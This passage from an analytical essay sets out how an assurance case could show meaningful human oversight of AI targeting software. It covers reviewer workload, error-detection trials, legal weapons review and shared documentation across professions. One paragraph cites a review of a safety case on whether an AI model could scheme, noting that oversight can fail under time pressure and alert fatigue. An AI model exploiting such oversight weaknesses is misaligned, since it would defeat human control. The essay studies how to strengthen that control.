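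Some changes call for narrower limits instead of a stop. In SACE, a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors may continue at low speed within a reduced operating domain. Similarly, the targeting team can continue at half the workload if one reviewer leaves the room. But if the second source fails, reducing the workload would not help, because the reviewers would have nothing to check the software against.

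### The six claims

Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as an operating situation, a state of the environment and a decision. In one such scenario for the targeting team, a reviewer is examining a supply site, families have moved in, and the reviewer passes the site to the commander. The scenario leaves out the reviewer's beliefs because a false belief is only one possible cause of that decision, along with haste, lack of skill and pressure to approve. Each claim in the next table deals with a different kind of cause.

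| Claim | Illustrative evidence | Assumption | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information:** The reviewer has a recent source that the software did not use. | The exercise log shows one for 392 of 400 nominations. Reviewers rejected the other eight. | The supplier dates its images correctly. | Both sources show the roof and neither shows who is inside. |
| **Understanding:** Reviewers know where the software tends to go wrong. | Half of 50 unfamiliar scenes fooled the software. Reviewers predicted its success or failure correctly in 43. | The software in service is the version they studied. | The scenes repeat weaknesses covered in training, and a new weakness would surprise the reviewers. |
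| **Time:** Each nomination gets a full check. | Observers timed 200 full checks, which took four minutes on average. | Both reviewers are present and have no other work. | The software produces 40 nominations an hour. |
| **Competence:** Reviewers can identify targets without the software. | Each got at least 45 of 50 right in a test without it. | The test images are as hard as those from the district. | Reviewers lose the skill once the software does most of the searching. |
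| **Authority:** Either reviewer can reject a nomination without permission. | Standing orders allow it. Reviewers rejected 20 of 20 bad nominations while an acting commander pressed for approval. | Real commanders accept refusals too. | Reviewers who refuse often receive poor appraisals. |
| **Effective refusal:** A refusal stops the attack before it does harm. | Testers sent 60 refusals at random moments before launch, and all 60 stopped the attack. | The radio link works. | The decisive fact arrives after launch. |

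The defeater to the information claim is serious because a second source can fail for the same reason as the first. Hawkins and colleagues point out that identical spare components in a machine have the same weaknesses as the originals and fail on the same inputs, so the spares have to be different. Similarly, a second photograph of the roof adds little, but a patrol's report of children in the yard could change the decision. The author can answer the defeater by requiring a source that reveals whether people are present and excluding supply sites without one.

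The case relies on the second reviewer to provide time for full checks, and on the second source for independence. If both reviewers examined every nomination, the same image could mislead them both, and the team could handle only half as many nominations.

To support the understanding claim, the software has to explain its output in a form that reviewers can use. Habli and colleagues suggest judging explanations by the philosopher Paul Grice's four maxims for cooperative conversation (quantity, quality, relevance and manner). Reviewers can learn very little from a score of 0.87 alone, but if the software warns that the score is based only on the vehicle's outline because the thermal image was missing, they have something specific to check.

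Understanding and competence have separate tests because the team needs two kinds of expertise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. Loss of skill is a serious defeater for the competence claim because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, people generally have to take over from an automated system in difficult or unusual situations. The three-month limit on test results addresses this defeater, provided reviewers who fail are taken off duty.

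The authority claim is the easiest to support on paper, because standing orders can grant the power to refuse in one sentence. Habli and colleagues warn that people cannot oversee AI properly if their organisation does not make them feel safe disagreeing with it. The exercise in which an actor played the commander is better evidence than the orders, but the reviewers knew that the actor would not write their appraisals. The approver could reduce this doubt by comparing the appraisals of officers who refuse often with those of officers who rarely refuse.

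To answer the last defeater, the author has to narrow the case to judgement up to launch, because a refusal has no effect once the weapon is in the air. If the flight lasts 90 seconds, the commander has to judge what will probably be true 90 seconds later. This may be reasonable for a parked lorry on an empty track, but the limits should exclude a supply site beside a school at closing time.

### Working out the time claim

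Writing only that "a trained officer reviews each nomination" would have been simpler but inadequate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises a similar shortcut in a case about whether an AI model could scheme, or covertly pursue its own aims. The reviewers objected that the case relied on human oversight without adequately specifying what the overseers would do. They also noted that AI output may exceed what people can realistically review, and that oversight is vulnerable to time pressure and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to frequent warnings.

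The targeting team's two reviewers have 120 minutes of working time between them in each hour. At 4 minutes a review, they can handle 120 ÷ 4 = 30 nominations an hour. Forty nominations an hour would need 160 minutes, so the time claim fails at that rate.

If the reviewers keep up with 40 nominations an hour, each one gets three minutes and they have to skip part of the check. If they take four minutes on each, the queue grows by ten every hour. After an hour and a half, 15 nominations are waiting, and a new one will wait half an hour. By then its image is older than the operating limits allow, so the shortage of time also defeats the information claim.

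The author has to write the limit of 30 into the case, where the commander and the approver can both see it. A rate of 30 an hour is workable only if nominations arrive evenly, one every two minutes, and no check overruns. Real nominations come in bursts. If they arrive at random and every check takes exactly four minutes, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 4 minutes at 24 nominations an hour and about 14 minutes at 28. At 30, the average wait keeps growing. The headquarters should treat 30 as the maximum and 24 as its working limit, much as the drone's limit is 12 km/h although it can survive 15. The software can enforce this by holding back any nominations above 24 an hour and discarding them when their images become too old.

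The commander's time also limits how many nominations the team can handle. If the commander takes two minutes to read a note and decide, and reviewers forward nine in ten nominations, 24 nominations an hour will take up about 43 minutes of the commander's time. The case therefore has to assume that the commander, or a deputy with the same authority, has few other duties during the shift. A commander who could spare only half of each hour could decide on only 15 nominations in that time, even though the reviewers can handle 30 an hour.

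The four-minute figure may also be wrong. Habli and colleagues describe hospital nurses who are required to have a written prescription before they give a drug, but who sometimes give the drug first in an emergency and receive the prescription later. Targeting reviewers may also adapt their procedure, for example by opening the second source only for nominations that look odd. Observers should therefore time reviews during ordinary shifts as well as demonstrations, including the first review after a break. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that drivers who take over from an automated car need around 35 seconds to stabilise its steering, and reviewers may likewise need time to work out what changed while they were away.

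### Working out the detection claim

Because the six claims must all hold at the same time, the case also includes a claim about whole decisions, that the team rejects at least 95 per cent of wrong nominations. Testers check this claim with a seeded-error trial.

Habli and colleagues give a civilian example of such a target. A satellite service that watches for wildfires must identify 95 per cent of the active fires its instrument captures, and its false alarms must not exceed 52 a month, the average for an existing service. The targeting case likewise limits wrong rejections to 15 per cent of correct nominations, though this figure is invented.

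To calculate how many planted errors the testers need, suppose the team is on the borderline and rejects exactly 95 per cent of errors. If the trials are independent, it has a 0.95 chance of rejecting the first error, 0.95 × 0.95 of rejecting the first two, and 0.95ⁿ of rejecting n in a row. The testers want a borderline team to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

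They therefore need 59 trials without a miss. If they want to allow one miss, they have to add the chance of exactly one:

0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

The smallest number that satisfies this is 93. The "95 per cent confidence" describes how well the test screens out teams that are no better than borderline, not the chance that a team that passes meets the claim.

Passing is difficult even for a good team, as the next table shows.

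| Test plan | Chance that a team passes if it truly rejects 95% of errors | 98% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 trials, no misses | 4.8% | 30% | 55% |
| 93 trials, at most one miss | 5.0% | 44% | 76% |

A team that catches 98 per cent of errors would fail the shorter test 70 per cent of the time. The longer test passes good teams more often and borderline teams about as often, but the testers have to choose it before they start. If they begin with 59 trials, see one miss and then add 34, a borderline team's chance of passing rises from about 5 to 7.5 per cent. If they repeat the 59-trial test up to five times and report only a success, that team's chance is 22 per cent.

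#### Why sixty trials may count as twenty

All these figures depend on independent trials, and a military unit rarely has enough crews to provide them. Suppose that 19 crews in 20 always open the second source and catch every error, while the other one never opens it and catches none. On average, crews reject 95 per cent of errors. If testers give 20 errors to each of three crews, there is an 86 per cent chance (0.95³) that all three crews open the second source and the testers see 60 successes out of 60, although the average rate is only borderline. Because each crew catches either every error or none, the 19 trials after a crew's first add no information.

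Real crews differ less sharply. Statisticians who study people in groups often divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of trials per group and r is the correlation between results from the same group. With 20 trials per crew and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 60 trials provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. A borderline team would pass 21 independent trials without a miss about a third of the time. To match 59 independent trials, the testers would need about 171 trials, which would require nine crews at 20 trials each.

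If the same three crews will operate the system, the approver doesn't need to generalise to other crews. The case can then make a separate claim about each crew, with 59 trials per crew. But a crew that finds one planted error may look harder for the next, so its later trials are not independent of its earlier ones.

The errors can also be too similar. Fifty-nine versions of the same misleading shadow mostly test whether reviewers have learned to spot misleading shadows. Hawkins and colleagues want testers to justify how well their test cases cover the operating conditions, combinations of those conditions, and rare events with serious consequences. For the targeting team, such an event might be a supply site becoming a shelter that morning. If the approver wants 95 per cent detection of that error, the trial needs 59 varied examples of it.

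The testing takes time, especially if the testers keep errors rare so that reviewers do not come to expect them. With one planted error in every 20 nominations, 59 errors require 1,180 nominations, which would take the team about 49 hours at 24 an hour.

### What York's methods leave to be added

Much of this structure comes from the University of York's methods. The BIG ("balanced, integrated and grounded") argument links several smaller ones. An ethical argument at the top relies on a safety argument about the whole system, which is based on SACE. The safety argument relies in turn on arguments about the AI models inside the system. In the targeting case, evidence about how often the software mistakes tractors for military lorries belongs in the model argument, while the workload and detection claims belong in the system argument. If a new version of the software mistakes twice as many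 tractors for lorries, the author can trace the effect to the system argument and check whether the reviewers will still catch enough of the errors.

SACE, however, covers the safety of systems that can decide without direct human control, and it treats people mainly as operators who may have to take over. It excludes legal and ethical questions and does not define "sufficiently safe", so whoever writes the case has to take that definition from elsewhere. A team could therefore satisfy a good safety case even if its members rejected the right nominations for poor reasons.

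The BIG argument has a more obvious place for judgement. Habli and colleagues regard respect for human autonomy as fundamental to effective oversight, because without it people become a weaker safeguard in decision-support systems. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), an earlier York paper, gives the details through its main example, a robotic taxi service. In that example, people near the taxi should be able to stop or avoid it if it malfunctions, so they need time, knowledge, skills and accessible controls. The paper mentions these requirements but does not develop the claims that support them. The six claims in the targeting case develop the requirements and add an independent source and the authority to refuse.

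The taxi example also differs because a passenger who stops the taxi is making a decision about her own journey, whereas a reviewer is deciding what will happen to somebody else. The York pattern includes a claim that those affected can give informed consent or opt out, or that a trusted regulator can consent for them. Families near a supply site cannot opt out of an attack, and it is hard to imagine a regulator they would trust to consent to one for them.

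The pattern also rules out arrangements in which any group bears only risk. If nobody can remove such an arrangement, the working assumption is that deployment would not be ethically acceptable. Taken literally, this could exclude almost any weapon that endangers civilians. A supporter might reply that the families benefit if the software leads to fewer mistaken attacks than the old method. That would need evidence, and the number of mistaken attacks might not fall if the headquarters uses the software to attack many more targets.

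The targeting case therefore also needs a claim about law. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that technical indicators can never replace the human judgements that the law requires, such as whether a person or object is a lawful target. Individuals and their commanders are responsible for those judgements. Neither the software's score nor the reviewers' record in trials can establish whether a particular attack is lawful. The claim might be that the commander decides, for each target, whether it is a military objective and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

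As evidence, the commander could record reasons for 40 decisions in an exercise, and two legal advisers could assess those reasons without knowing how the attacks turned out. The claim assumes that the reviewers' notes include what the commander needs to know about civilians. Its strongest defeater is that the commander has only two minutes to decide, which may be enough for a lorry on an empty track but not for a warehouse in a village. The author could respond by requiring a slower procedure, with a lawyer present, for every site within 300 metres of a home.

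### The approver's decision

Suppose the headquarters has asked to use the software day and night at up to 40 nominations an hour, and the team has passed a properly designed detection trial in daylight at 24 an hour. The approver can approve all or part of the request, or refuse it.

The evidence does not support full approval of the request as it stands, because the time claim fails at 40 nominations an hour and nobody tested the team at night. Full approval would be reasonable if the headquarters had asked only for daylight use at 24 an hour and the author had answered the main defeaters. The approver would still have to accept the remaining errors. If one nomination in ten is wrong and the team misses 5 per cent of those, it will approve about 1.2 wrong targets in a ten-hour day. If only one nomination in 100 is wrong and the team still misses 5 per cent of those, it will approve about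 one wrong target every eight days. Hawkins and colleagues note that the people who judge whether a risk is acceptable are often not those who bear it, and they want the basis for the judgement in writing.

Under **approval with limits**, the approver signs for daylight use at 24 nominations an hour, with both reviewers present and the slower procedure for sites near homes. SACE allows developers to restrict the conditions of use, what the system does, or both. At night, for example, the software could still mark possible vehicles on a map for reconnaissance patrols but not nominate anything for attack. Each limit needs something to enforce it, such as the software's cap on nominations, and a named person who will notice if it fails. According to the external review of the DeepMind case, tests of a product cannot justify deployment without evidence about the processes and organisation around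 it. This headquarters would need to show, for example, that its duty roster provides two reviewers on every shift.

Refusal is appropriate when no practical limit on the team's use would make the top claim true. For example, if the supposedly independent source is a cropped copy of the software's own image, the information claim fails even at one nomination an hour. Refusal is also appropriate if reviewers give way whenever a commander insists. A single miss in the 59-trial test is weaker grounds for permanent refusal, since even a very good team will often have one. The approver can withhold approval while the testers find out why the team missed the error and plan a larger trial.

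If the headquarters refuses the software, it will keep choosing targets by its old method, which also produces mistakes, so testers should measure mistakes with and without the software. Suppose that officers working without it consider five nominations an hour and wrongly approve two in every 100, which is one mistake every ten hours on average. With the software, the team wrongly approves only one nomination in 200, but it considers 24 an hour and so makes a mistake about every eight hours. People in the district would face slightly more mistaken attacks even though the error rate per nomination had fallen to a quarter of what it was.

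## Whether four professions can share one document

The targeting team's operating limits depend on knowledge from several professions. Engineers timed the reviews, lawyers know which sites need extra care, and only the commander can keep two reviewers on every shift. The argument for putting all of this into one assurance case has four steps:

1. Engineers, lawyers, commanders and policymakers each hold part of what an approver needs to know.
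2. These parts depend on one another, so a change to one can make another false.
3. A single explicit argument exposes the gaps and conflicts between them.
4. A shared case therefore improves the decision whether to deploy.

Steps 1 and 2 are fairly easy to support. Step 3 assumes that the four professions understand the document well enough to find a gap, and step 4 assumes that the approver will act on what they find.

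### What each profession brings

An article in Just Security describes human control as a series of judgements that developers, commanders and operators make at different stages of a system's life. A developer's choice of training images, for example, affects which mistakes a reviewer will have to catch a year later. Lawyers and policymakers add judgements about what the team may do and how much risk is acceptable. The table shows a typical division of work, although national rules differ.

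| Profession | Supplies | Looks for in the case | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Test results and known weaknesses | Use outside the conditions they tested | The release of a version that fails its tests |
| Lawyers | The applicable rules and any restrictions on use | Evidence of which targets the team can tell apart | The adoption of an unlawful weapon, if national rules make their review binding |
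| Commanders | Staff, time and working procedures | Limits that the headquarters will have to keep | Use of the system in their own operations |
| Policymakers | The level of acceptable risk, with reasons | A justification they can defend in public | Approval or funding |

The right to stop something is different from the right to advise against it. For example, a legal adviser in a headquarters usually advises on a particular attack, and the commander decides. If an objection is only advice, the assurance case should record it, because nothing else will force the approver to consider it.

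The slower procedure for sites within 300 metres of a home shows how the parts depend on one another. Suppose that a quarter of nominations are near homes, and that the commander needs ten minutes for each of these, with a lawyer present, instead of two. Reviewers forward nine nominations in ten, so the average nomination takes up this much of the commander's time:

0.9 × (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2) = 3.6 minutes

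At 24 nominations an hour, the commander has 86 minutes of work to do every hour, and the team can handle only 16 nominations in that time. The lawyers' condition is sensible and the engineers' timings are accurate, but together they make the claim that the commander has enough time false. The headquarters could add a second decision-maker of the same rank or accept fewer nominations. The problem could easily go unnoticed in four separate reports, because the lawyers have no reason to calculate the commander's workload and the engineers may not know about the new procedure.

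### One document, several readings

In 1989 the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer described how people with different aims built up a natural history museum at Berkeley between 1907 and 1939. Its director, Joseph Grinnell, wanted evidence about evolution and the environment. Amateur collectors wanted to preserve a record of California's wildlife, and trappers wanted payment. They worked together through specimens, maps and standard forms that each group could use for its own purposes. A trapper could record where and when he had caught an animal without knowing or accepting Grinnell's theory.

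An assurance case may work as what Star and Griesemer called a boundary object, which is flexible enough to suit each group and stable enough for all of them to recognise it as the same thing. If so, the four professions can cooperate without agreeing on why human judgement matters. An engineer may value the reviewer as a safeguard against software errors, while a lawyer may care more that a person bound by the law makes the decision. Both can accept the claim that reviewers may reject a nomination without permission, and use the same evidence for it.

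The flexibility also carries a risk, because people may agree on a phrase that each understands differently. The engineers may take "A person reviews every nomination" to mean a four-minute check against a second source. The commander may take it to mean that somebody on the staff has seen the nomination, and a minister may take it to mean that a human being made the decision. An analyst who approves 90 targets at 20 seconds each would satisfy the commander's reading, and perhaps the minister's, but not the engineers'.

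Seraphin and Miles, in *Toward a Balanced Approach*, describe how a loosely defined term did damage in biology. The US government paused funding for new "gain-of-function" research, a type of virology that includes changing a pathogen's ability to cause disease. Scientists had no agreed definition of the term, so the three-year pause also affected studies of how well vaccines would work against mutated seasonal flu, although officials had not meant to affect work on naturally occurring viruses. The government's advisory board later found that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need oversight.

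Military AI has similar problems with vocabulary. Seraphin and Miles interviewed 12 experts and concluded that diverging definitions of autonomy may impede regulation. Warner and Romansky (2026), in *The lack of a shared lexicon is undermining responsible AI-military integration*, argue that poor data and a lack of shared definitions contribute more to the difficulty of governing military AI than advanced weapons themselves do. Schwarz and Bode (2026), in *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle*, describe "lifecycle" as a term that has proliferated across contexts. Even this term could cause trouble, because a supplier may think of the lifecycle as ending at delivery, when the headquarters' part begins.

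The museum could work despite many such differences because the trapper and the zoologist never had to sign a joint conclusion, but an approver has to reach one. The four professions need a shared meaning for a word only where one profession's conclusion becomes another's premise. In the targeting case, the engineers' "full check" supports the lawyers' view that the team can verify its targets. The author could define "full check" as opening the second source and recording whether it shows people. A lawyer who thought this check inadequate could then say so, whereas without the definition the disagreement might go unnoticed.

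### Whether readers can find the gaps

In *Ethical Assurance*, Burr and Leslie (2021) expect assurance cases to help people inside and outside an organisation find weak arguments and missing evidence, so they want the language to be plain and, where possible, non-technical. They acknowledge that cases are often intricate, partly because the diagrams use different types of arrow for different relations. A commander used to flow charts might read the arrows in a Goal Structuring Notation diagram as a sequence of steps, or overlook the small diamond that marks an unfinished branch.

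A project can test whether the four professions can share one document before relying on it. Testers could remove the claim about the commander's time from the targeting case and ask readers from each profession what is missing. Half the readers in each profession would receive the argument as a diagram and half would receive it in prose. The groups would need to be fairly large. If five of six lawyers found the gap in prose and two of six found it in the diagram, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time.

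Readers who understand the notation may still read only their own part. Suppose any one reader finds a given flaw 70 per cent of the time. If only one profession reads each part, 30 per cent of the flaws are missed. If all four read everything and find flaws independently, fewer than 1 per cent are missed (0.3⁴). The real figure would be higher, because the four readers share some assumptions and each may suppose that somebody else has checked the difficult parts.

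Even if the case exposes every gap, the approver may sign it because the system is already late. Testing whether a shared case improves decisions would require comparing mock approval boards. Half would receive one shared case, and half would receive four separate reports with the same facts and planted conflicts. Testers would count how many boards found each conflict and how many approved the system anyway. Both groups would need equal time for discussion, or testers might attribute to the shared case what people learned by talking.

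The best example of cooperation in Seraphin and Miles's article is the F-35 fighter programme, whose steering board brings together technical experts, military users and policy specialists from several countries. The board helped the partners agree on changes such as a drag chute for Norway's icy runways, while export versions have a larger radar signature to protect American stealth technology. But the board's members talk continually, so its record is at least as much evidence for regular meetings as for shared paperwork. Seraphin and Miles also chose the fighter and the virology pause because they were clear illustrations, so the two examples cannot show how often better dialogue leads to better decisions. Their institute belongs to a US defence-industry association.

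### The legal weapons review

Lawyers already have their own formal process, the legal weapons review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review can therefore clear the weapon, bar it or restrict its use. Reviewers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective.

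Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, consider legal reviews critical for restricting autonomous weapons to circumstances where they can predictably and reliably comply with the law. They also point to limited state practice and a lack of standard methods. The United States has not ratified Additional Protocol I, whose Article 36 requires such reviews, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. Buchan (2026) examines whether Article 36 has become customary law, which could bind states outside the treaty.

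It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only recommends. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) suggest that AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war should arguably face the same review as a weapon. They doubt that reviewers could reach a conclusive answer, because it may not be possible to determine in advance how the software will behave. This objection is strongest against clearing software for every use. Article 36's words "in some or all circumstances" let a reviewer clear the targeting software for parked vehicles in daylight and restrict all other uses. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that decision-support systems need safeguards beyond the formal review in any event, with attention to law throughout the system's life.

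An assurance case can provide evidence for the legal review without replacing it. Suppose a legal reviewer asks whether the team can tell a military supply site from a shelter. The case gives the detection trial's results and conditions, and any remaining defeaters. If the reviewer restricts the kinds of site that the team may consider, the case's author adds the restriction to the operating limits and rechecks whether the staff have enough time. Buchan describes the review as a "dyadic process" that can help inform commanders how to use technologies such as AI lawfully, and a commander could find the resulting restrictions in the case.

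The state's lawyers must still decide whether the weapon is lawful. A team could exercise excellent judgement with a munition that a treaty bans, so even a true top claim would not make the weapon lawful. The assurance case and the legal review can also become circular, with each citing the other as evidence that the checking procedure is adequate. To avoid this, the author should trace each claim to a trial, a record or a stated legal reason, and name the person responsible for the claim.

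Timing is another difficulty. If lawyers review the software when the ministry buys it, nobody may yet know who will operate it or how many reviewers will be on duty, so the lawyers have to assume that the human safeguards will exist. The assurance case can keep that assumption visible until someone checks it in the headquarters. Some practitioners also want legal work to begin earlier. Australian Defence Magazine's *Lawful by Design Industry Workshop* describes training in which companies apply the law to fictional autonomous weapons during research and development, well before the formal review. According to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*, states may have to vary their usual approach to reviews because of AI's particular characteristics.

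A 2026 special issue of the *Australian Army Journal* covers legal review and human judgement together. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, its editors, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic, point out that AI may change which options commanders see, how fast they must decide and what chances they have to intervene. The legal question therefore includes whether military institutions can sustain lawful judgement, which is close to the targeting case's top claim. The 12 articles include one by Damian Copeland on Article 36 reviews across the "assurance lifecycle" and one by Ingvild Bode and Anna Nadibaidze on human control and judgement across the AI lifecycle. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, Bode (2026) told a UN meeting in Geneva in June that human agency is an under-recognised dimension of judgement and control, and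 linked it to practical steps at deployment and in use. A review at the point of purchase would come too early to observe that agency.

### Claims about ethics and proportionality

Burr and Leslie argue that the method can support claims about fairness, accountability and other ethical goals as well as safety. Ethical claims fit the form of an assurance case, but they need both evidence and moral reasons. A trial can show that reviewers spend four minutes on each nomination, but the claim that four minutes is enough care for a decision about people's lives needs a moral reason. The case's author can write that reason into the diagram as a justification, and a reader who rejects it will know that more trials wouldn't settle the dispute.

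The York ethics pattern, by Zoe Porter and colleagues, is meant to support the broader claim that using a system in its intended context is ethically acceptable. Giving each ethical principle its own branch makes it harder to leave one out. But if a faster team protects more soldiers and endangers more civilians, the diagram can display the conflict without showing how much weight each group should receive.

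*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), a proposal to the Council of Europe, makes the assurance case the last part of a larger process. The process begins with a preliminary analysis of risks in context, which determines how much scrutiny the project needs. Project teams then involve the people affected, assess the effects on their rights and plan how to reduce any harm. Finally, they build the assurance case in three repeated steps: they set goals and the properties needed to meet them, act to give the system those properties, and collect evidence of those actions.

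The last step has the same weakness as a checklist, because evidence that an action was taken does not show that it worked. A targeting case built on this framework would need both a certificate showing that every reviewer attended a course on civilian harm and the seeded-error trial, which shows whether the reviewers can recognise a shelter.

Consultation is also harder in war. Burr and Leslie argue that a case needs participation to be morally legitimate, and that participation protects against "ethics washing", in which an organisation uses ethical language for show. An army cannot ask families in enemy territory to comment on its targeting software. It could consult former residents or specialists in civilian harm, who might know that people in the district shelter in warehouses. Their advice could improve the case, but it would not mean that the families had agreed to it.

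The hardest legal claim concerns proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A critic can object that no document written beforehand could settle this, because the expected harm and the advantage both change. Suppose the software nominates a fuel store beside two occupied houses as a target. At nine o'clock, the commander expects an enemy column to refuel there. At ten, the commander learns that the column has taken another road. The families are still in the houses, but destroying the store now brings much less advantage, so an attack that was lawful an hour earlier may now be unlawful.

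A defender of the assurance case can reply that it claims only that whoever decides about the fuel store will have the information, time, skill and authority to make the judgement, not what the judgement should be. This reply is sound, and testers can check the claim by delivering the ten o'clock report during an exercise and seeing whether the commander reconsiders. But the information claim in the worked case covers only the target, not the advantage of destroying it. News about the column would come from the operations staff, so the case also needs a claim that this news will reach the commander in time.

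The reply would fail if someone had already weighed civilian deaths against military advantage for the commander. Suppose a standing order allows any attack with fewer than five expected civilian deaths. A commander who treats that number as permission is relying on the judgement of someone who didn't know where the column would go. The assurance case should therefore disclose any such threshold and provide evidence that commanders refuse attacks below it when the military advantage is small.

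### What Britain's directive requires

The UK Ministry of Defence already asks defence projects to bring much of this material together. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936) applies to every defence project that includes AI, and uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended ones. Compliance depends on how a system does its work, so the document does not list acceptable and unacceptable systems, and each project has to explain its own design.

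*Implementing Dependable AI in Defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that projects must integrate AI-specific risks into their broader safety cases, monitor performance, and ensure that systems work reliably in the conditions they were designed for. Suppliers must demonstrate their competence and provide assurance for their products, including where the data came from. The ministry requires suitably qualified and experienced staff, and the person responsible for this must work with the organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer on training.

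The ministry tells organisations to adapt their existing processes instead of creating duplicates. For the targeting software, this favours a short central argument that links to the safety case, the legal review and the ethical risk assessment. Copying all three into one file would leave the lawyers with two versions of their conclusions.

The directive's cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state", since many supporting tools were still in development in November 2024. Project teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The ministry had already circulated preliminary tools internally, including question sets for AI assurance and a template for describing a model. It also promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review is due by November 2026.

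A system may therefore comply with the policy while some requirements remain unmet, and an approver needs to see which ones. An unfinished form may pose little risk, but without evidence that reviewers can detect errors, the top claim lacks its main support. Some evidence may also be hard to obtain. The Military Aviation Authority (2025), Britain's regulator for military flying, warns that differences between AI and traditional software may create risks that are hard to quantify in a system's safety case. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines further practical challenges in applying the directive.

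### Integrators

Somebody has to connect the professions' contributions. Müller and colleagues use the term "integrators" for the people who fit AI into existing systems and organisations. Integrators help developers understand how people will use the software, and help users interpret what it displays. Ideally they join before anyone writes the specification, then help to choose data, test the software, fit it in alongside other sources of intelligence and train its users. Müller and colleagues argue that inquiries often neglect integrators because people blame either a design fault or user error when something goes wrong.

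In one of their examples, from 1942, Japanese forces reused the code name "AF" for a place that American codebreakers suspected was Midway. The Americans broadcast a false report that Midway was short of water, and the Japanese soon sent a message that "AF" was short of water. Müller and colleagues blame poor integration, since users can give away the secret even when the mathematics behind a code is sound. Better training could have led the Japanese to use several code names.

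The targeting team could make a similar mistake with the software's scores. To the developers, a score of 0.87 might mean that 87 per cent of test images with that score showed a military lorry. An officer might read it as an 87 per cent chance that the target is lawful. The decision would then rest on a misunderstanding, even if the software worked as designed and the officer followed the procedure. An integrator who knows both groups is well placed to notice the discrepancy and write a shared definition into the assurance case.

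Müller and colleagues write about decisions to start wars, where it may be impossible to learn afterwards whether the advice was right. Targeting offers more chances to check, so integrators can test their explanations, and they need to because an integrator who misunderstands a term may pass the mistake on to everyone. The lawyers and commanders should therefore explain important claims back to the engineers in their own words. The integrator also needs an outside reviewer, because someone who has spent a year making a system work may look mainly for evidence that it works.

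### Secrecy and suppliers' data

The four professions can test an argument only if they are allowed to read it. Opinio Juris' *Legal Reviews of Military AI* (2026) accepts that states have legitimate reasons to protect the results of legal reviews and the technical detail behind them. It suggests that states could still build confidence by disclosing how they conduct reviews, at what stages and against which standards.

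That may be enough for another government, but the approver needs the substance. The operating limits are especially sensitive. An enemy who learned that the targeting team could check 24 nominations an hour might put out 40 decoys, and one who knew that the team worked only in daylight would move at night. A public version of the case could include the types of claim and evidence but omit the figures. In the full version, the author should leave a marker wherever evidence is too secret for some readers. The marker should name a cleared person who has examined the evidence and state what that person concluded. Otherwise a lawyer may assume that a missing page covers a minor detail when it describes the software's failures near schools.

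Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with if the supplier won't let anyone on the government's side see the data. The targeting case depends on a second source that the software does not use. Testers could disconnect that source from the network, and if the software's nominations change, the source isn't independent. Even if the nominations stay the same, the supplier may have trained the software on old images from that source, so both could miss the same things. The supplier could let an independent assessor inspect the training records without giving the ministry a copy. If it refuses, the claim of independence remains unsupported, and the approver should require a different source or withhold approval.

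### Who signs

The document can have several authors, but someone has to answer for all of it. If the engineers, lawyers and commander each sign only their own parts, nobody has taken responsibility for the 26 minutes an hour that the commander lacks. Each profession should sign the claims it can support and list what it relies on from the others. The lawyers might write that their conclusion depends on at most 16 nominations an hour, and the commander would sign a commitment to keep to that rate. The approver then signs for the connections between the parts and for the remaining risk.

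Allies may need separate signatures for the same system. Assaad and colleagues note that joint development under AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, raises problems of differing legal requirements, assurance standards and responsibility. The three countries could share the engineering evidence, but the United States, unlike Australia and Britain, has not joined Additional Protocol I. Each country would need its own legal conclusion, and any resulting restriction might change the workload and staffing in its assurance case.

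Signatories should also be able to record disagreement. Suppose the engineers and the commander accept the case, but a lawyer thinks ten minutes is too short for any warehouse in a village. If the four agree on softer wording that everyone can sign, the approver may never learn of the objection. The lawyer should be able to enter the objection as a defeater, in her own words, and the approver should have to answer it in writing before the software goes into service.

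## Why a persuasive case can still be wrong

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent inquiry, concluded that a careful safety case would have exposed the fire risk and prevented the accident.

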